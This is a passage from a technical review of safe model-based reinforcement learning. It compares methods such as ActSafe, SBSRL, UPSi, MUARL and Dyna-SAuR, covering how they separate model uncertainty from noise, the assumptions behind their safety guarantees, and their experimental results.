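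Learning has two phases. In the first, the agent ignores the task reward and picks the permitted policy whose trajectories have the highest total model uncertainty. The resulting data reduce the uncertainty, which makes more policies permissible. For example, a policy with a predicted cost of 15 and a margin of 12 for model uncertainty has a worst-case cost of 27, which exceeds a budget of 25. If new data reduce the margin to 8, the worst case falls to 23 and the agent may use the policy. In the second phase, the agent maximises the reward under the most favourable plausible model while still limiting the cost under the least favourable one.

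ActSafe treats noise and model uncertainty separately. It accounts for noise only by averaging the cost under each model, and it uses model uncertainty to make the agent pessimistic about safety and optimistic about reward and exploration.

As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. After enough episodes, the agent can also find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one it can safely reach. (For this result, the final policy maximises reward under the *least* favourable model.) The proof makes four assumptions:

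- The dynamics and the cost change at a limited rate as the state and action change, and all policies are continuous.
- Every step adds independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance everywhere.
- The designer already has at least one policy that meets the budget.
- The true dynamics belong to the class of functions generated by the Gaussian process's *kernel*, which determines how closely outcomes at nearby inputs are related, and their complexity (the norm in that class) is below a fixed bound.

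The canoeist's river would break some of these requirements. Its turbulence is uniformly distributed, and the size of the turbulence varies across the river. According to As and colleagues, their approach extends to varying noise and a broader class of distributions, which would cover this. But a canoeist who goes over the falls jumps back to the start, which breaks the requirement that the dynamics change at a limited rate. The guarantee limits only the average cost, so single runs can exceed the budget.

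The first tests of ActSafe, by As and colleagues, used Gaussian processes on two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, with ten episodes of exploration each. ActSafe incurred no safety cost. A version that planned with the mean model alone broke the safety limits, as did OPAX, which explores without regard to safety. Both later earned more reward than ActSafe.

For three Safety Gym tasks with camera images, ActSafe replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of latent-state models, which the guarantee doesn't cover. All agents first collected 200,000 steps of data without having to be safe. Over ten seeds, ActSafe then exceeded the budget much less than CPO and two model-based methods, LAMBDA and BSRP-Lag, though its return was slightly below LAMBDA's. In versions of the tasks with sparse rewards, ActSafe collected much more reward than an agent that only pursued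 the task reward, and exceeded the budget once.

The ensemble version can't search every plausible model for the worst case, so it uses a heuristic from MOPO and penalises uncertainty in the predicted cost. This penalty works only if the ensemble's disagreement is high where the model is wrong. Berger and colleagues found that disagreement can shrink along the rollouts of this type of model, which would make the method less pessimistic.

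### Checking a sample of models

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the search for the worst model with a finite check. Their method, SBSRL, draws $M$ complete dynamics functions from a Gaussian process before learning starts. After each episode, it clips any part of a function that lies outside the range the data now allow. It then picks the policy with the highest reward under the mean model, subject to two kinds of constraint:

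$$J_c(\pi,f_m)\le d-\Delta_\zeta\ \text{ for every sampled } f_m,\qquad J_\sigma(\pi)\ge d_\sigma.$$

SBSRL's first constraint keeps the expected safety cost within a slightly tightened budget under each sampled model. The second requires the policy to encounter at least a minimum total of model uncertainty, $J_\sigma$, so that the agent keeps learning. If the policy with the best predicted reward already meets this minimum, the agent doesn't explore further. If no safe policy meets it, learning stops. SBSRL treats noise and model uncertainty much as ActSafe does, averaging over noise within each model and requiring safety across models.

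With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the expected cost under the true dynamics stays within the budget in every episode. This guarantee assumes that the noise is independent and normal with constant variance, and that the true dynamics differ from a known initial model by a function in the kernel's class with norm below a known bound $B$. It also assumes that at least one policy meets the budget with some margin $\Delta$ under every model in the initial range. A second theorem shows that learning stops after finitely many episodes with a policy close to the best one the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe changes. This theorem also assumes that the initial model and the kernel are Lipschitz continuous, and that the information available from $N$ observations grows more slowly than the cube root of $N$.

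The safety proof works if at least one sampled function is within a small distance $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere. The tightening $\Delta_\zeta$ covers the remaining gap. For $D$ state variables, the required number of samples is

$$M\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log\bigl(1-e^{-D(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}\bigr)},$$

where $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$ is the probability that one coordinate of a random draw stays within $\zeta$ of the initial model everywhere. With $\delta=0.05$, $B=2$ and $\phi(\zeta)=3$, two state variables require about 66,000 samples and four require about 1.5 billion.

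A $\phi(\zeta)$ of 3 is also optimistic, because $\zeta$ must be below $\sigma_w\Delta/(\sqrt D\,T^2C_{\max})$, where $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $T$ the number of steps and $C_{\max}$ the largest cost per step. With two state variables, 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1, a margin of 1 and $\sigma_w=0.1$, this limit is about 0.000007. A random function will almost never match the truth this closely. Less noise makes the limit even stricter, because noise makes two models' trajectories harder to tell apart.

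Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is a conservative worst case. Their experiments used 30 samples with Gaussian processes and five with neural ensembles. The Gaussian process experiments also replaced the constraints with a fixed penalty on any excess over the budget, which a large enough reward could outweigh. The main experiments redrew the dynamics at every step. The theory doesn't cover this redrawing, which makes persistent model errors cancel out. In a separate comparison on the pendulum and the cart, the sampling methods gave similar returns. The only violations were small ones on the cart when the program drew new functions after each episode.

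SBSRL stayed within the budget on both of these tasks over five seeds and earned near-optimal returns. Applying the constraint only to the mean model led to violations on both. On the pendulum, SBSRL reached a good policy sooner than ActSafe.

SBSRL then used a five-member ensemble, first trained on 25,000 transitions from a safe controller, to drive a real remote-controlled car around obstacles. The safety cost was the energy lost in collisions, and the budget allowed minor bumps. Over 75 episodes and three seeds, SBSRL improved on the initial policy and stayed within the budget. In five simulated environments with 25 runs each, it stayed within the budget throughout learning and earned more reward than SOOPER, another safe method. MBPO, an ordinary model-based method, exceeded the budget on some tasks.

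The neural experiments include a rare comparison with pooling. One baseline constrains the predicted safety cost averaged over the ensemble members, which is the expected cost when the models are pooled. On the car, this led to higher collision costs than constraining each member separately. In the simulated environments, SBSRL earned about as much reward as this baseline and satisfied the constraints more reliably. As on the industrial benchmark, the baseline's higher safety costs suggest that the ensemble underestimated the cost of the policies the optimiser chose. Requiring safety under all five members corrected for this. A smaller budget for the pooled average might have worked as well, so the result is stronger evidence for extra caution than for separating model uncertainty from noise.

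### A filter with a separate limit on model uncertainty

Before allowing an action, a *predictive safety filter* looks for a short sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the one the agent proposed, keeps the system within its limits and ends in a state from which a known controller can keep it safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* (2025) points out that robust filters usually guard against the worst disturbances, which are a form of noise, but don't account for uncertainty in the learned model.

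*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) describes UPSi, a filter that treats model uncertainty and noise separately. UPSi uses Infoprop's noise estimate to calculate the set of states the system could reach at each future step, and requires every state in the set to be within the limits. It limits model uncertainty using Infoprop's fraction $K$, the share of the predicted variance that comes from noise. The average of $K$ over the state variables must stay above a threshold along the whole plan. With a threshold of 0.9 and a single state variable, the variance due to model error must be less than a ninth of the noise variance.

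UPSi separates model uncertainty from noise, so the agent can enter noisy places once the model has learned how noisy they are. A filter that limited total variance would keep the agent out of those places permanently, even where the noise is harmless.

But the condition measures epistemic variance relative to noise variance, so a model looks more certain when its errors are counted as noise. In the earlier parabola example, the straight-line ensemble at $x=2$ has a noise variance of 0.089 and an epistemic variance of 0.0018, so $K$ is about 0.98 and the prediction passes easily. The actual error there is 3.67, about 12 predicted standard deviations. If the noise estimate instead collapses towards zero, $K$ becomes small and the filter rejects almost every prediction.

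Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the calculated sets contain every state the real system can reach. The proof assumes that the noise is bounded and that the dynamics and uncertainty estimates vary smoothly. It also assumes that, wherever $K$ is high enough, the model never underestimates the noise and has negligible bias. The parabola example breaks the last assumption. The full method also requires an initial safe controller and a model that never gets worse as data are added. In simulations of a cart and pole with known constants, all 100,000 trajectories stayed inside the calculated sets.

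The version tested during learning uses a simpler calculation and treats the limits as soft, so it has no formal guarantee. Over eight seeds on a pendulum, a cart-pole and a drone, its returns were similar to those of MBPO and SAC, two standard methods without a filter. It also had fewer violations, especially on the cart-pole and the drone, than XMPSC, an earlier ensemble filter with no condition on model uncertainty.

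| | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPSi found no valid plan | 0.04% of steps | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| XMPSC found no valid plan | 0.56% of steps | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| UPSi changed the action (after training) | 11–52% of steps | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| UPSi's time per decision (in training) | 0.04–0.1 s | 0.3–1.7 s | 10–26 s |

UPSi intervened more often than XMPSC, which probably explains part of the improvement. The two filters also calculate reachable states differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the condition on model uncertainty. Ten seconds per decision is also too slow for a real drone.

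MUARL, the method in *Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, also limits danger and model uncertainty separately, but during planning instead of in a filter. It adds an evidential network to TD-MPC2, a planner that works with latent states. The planner constrains predicted safety cost and model uncertainty using separate penalty weights that adapt during use. Such weights push the planner back towards the limits but don't guarantee that every plan meets them.

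On navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, MUARL met its safety limits more often and had lower total safety costs than model-free methods and other model-based ones, with competitive task performance. In a separate task with a simulated car, its uncertainty estimates detected unfamiliar situations better than ensembles did. MUARL uses the separation between model uncertainty and noise, but results from Wizgall and colleagues on regression tasks suggest that evidential networks may separate the two less well than ensembles do.

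### Learning the filter inside the model

Planning before every action is slow, so Eisele and colleagues train a second policy to act as the filter in their method, Dyna-SAuR. For each state, this policy sets a boundary between permitted and forbidden actions, and the agent takes the permitted action closest to the one it proposed. The filter learns entirely in simulated rollouts. It receives a reward of 1 for each step in which the system is safe and the model's uncertainty is low. If the system fails or the uncertainty becomes too high, the rollout ends with a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$, the penalty is 100, which equals the total discounted reward for staying safe forever. Another small penalty discourages the filter from forbidding more actions than necessary.

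The filter treats entering an uncertain region like a crash. It separates noise from model uncertainty because Infoprop rollouts contain the noise but not the model error, and only the remaining epistemic uncertainty counts as a failure. As the agent collects real data, the model becomes certain about more regions, and the next version of the filter permits more. Safety is not formally guaranteed, since safety in the model carries over to the real system only if the model is accurate wherever it appears certain.

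Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR with ten seeds on two tasks, moving a cart and pole to a distant goal and controlling a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state variables. They compared it with PPO-Lagrangian, a model-free method that constrains expected cost; DH-RL, which learns a similar filter by interacting with a simulator; and Infoprop without a safety mechanism.

Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than any baseline, and at most one per seed on the cart. Its return was the highest of the three safe methods on the cart and similar to PPO-Lagrangian's on the walker. Infoprop without safety had a higher return on both tasks. The failure counts exclude the initial data collection, and PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL were given the same number of uncounted steps. The main ablations changed the filter's design but kept the rule against uncertain regions, so they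 don't show how much of the improvement came from that rule.

On the walker, the return levelled off, and the region where the model was certain grew less than on the cart. Dyna-SAuR gives the agent no reward for approaching the edge of that region, so the region expands only where the task takes the agent. Eisele and colleagues suggest adding active exploration. ActSafe's bonus for model uncertainty would be one way to do this, with the filter still blocking actions that lead to states where the model is too uncertain.
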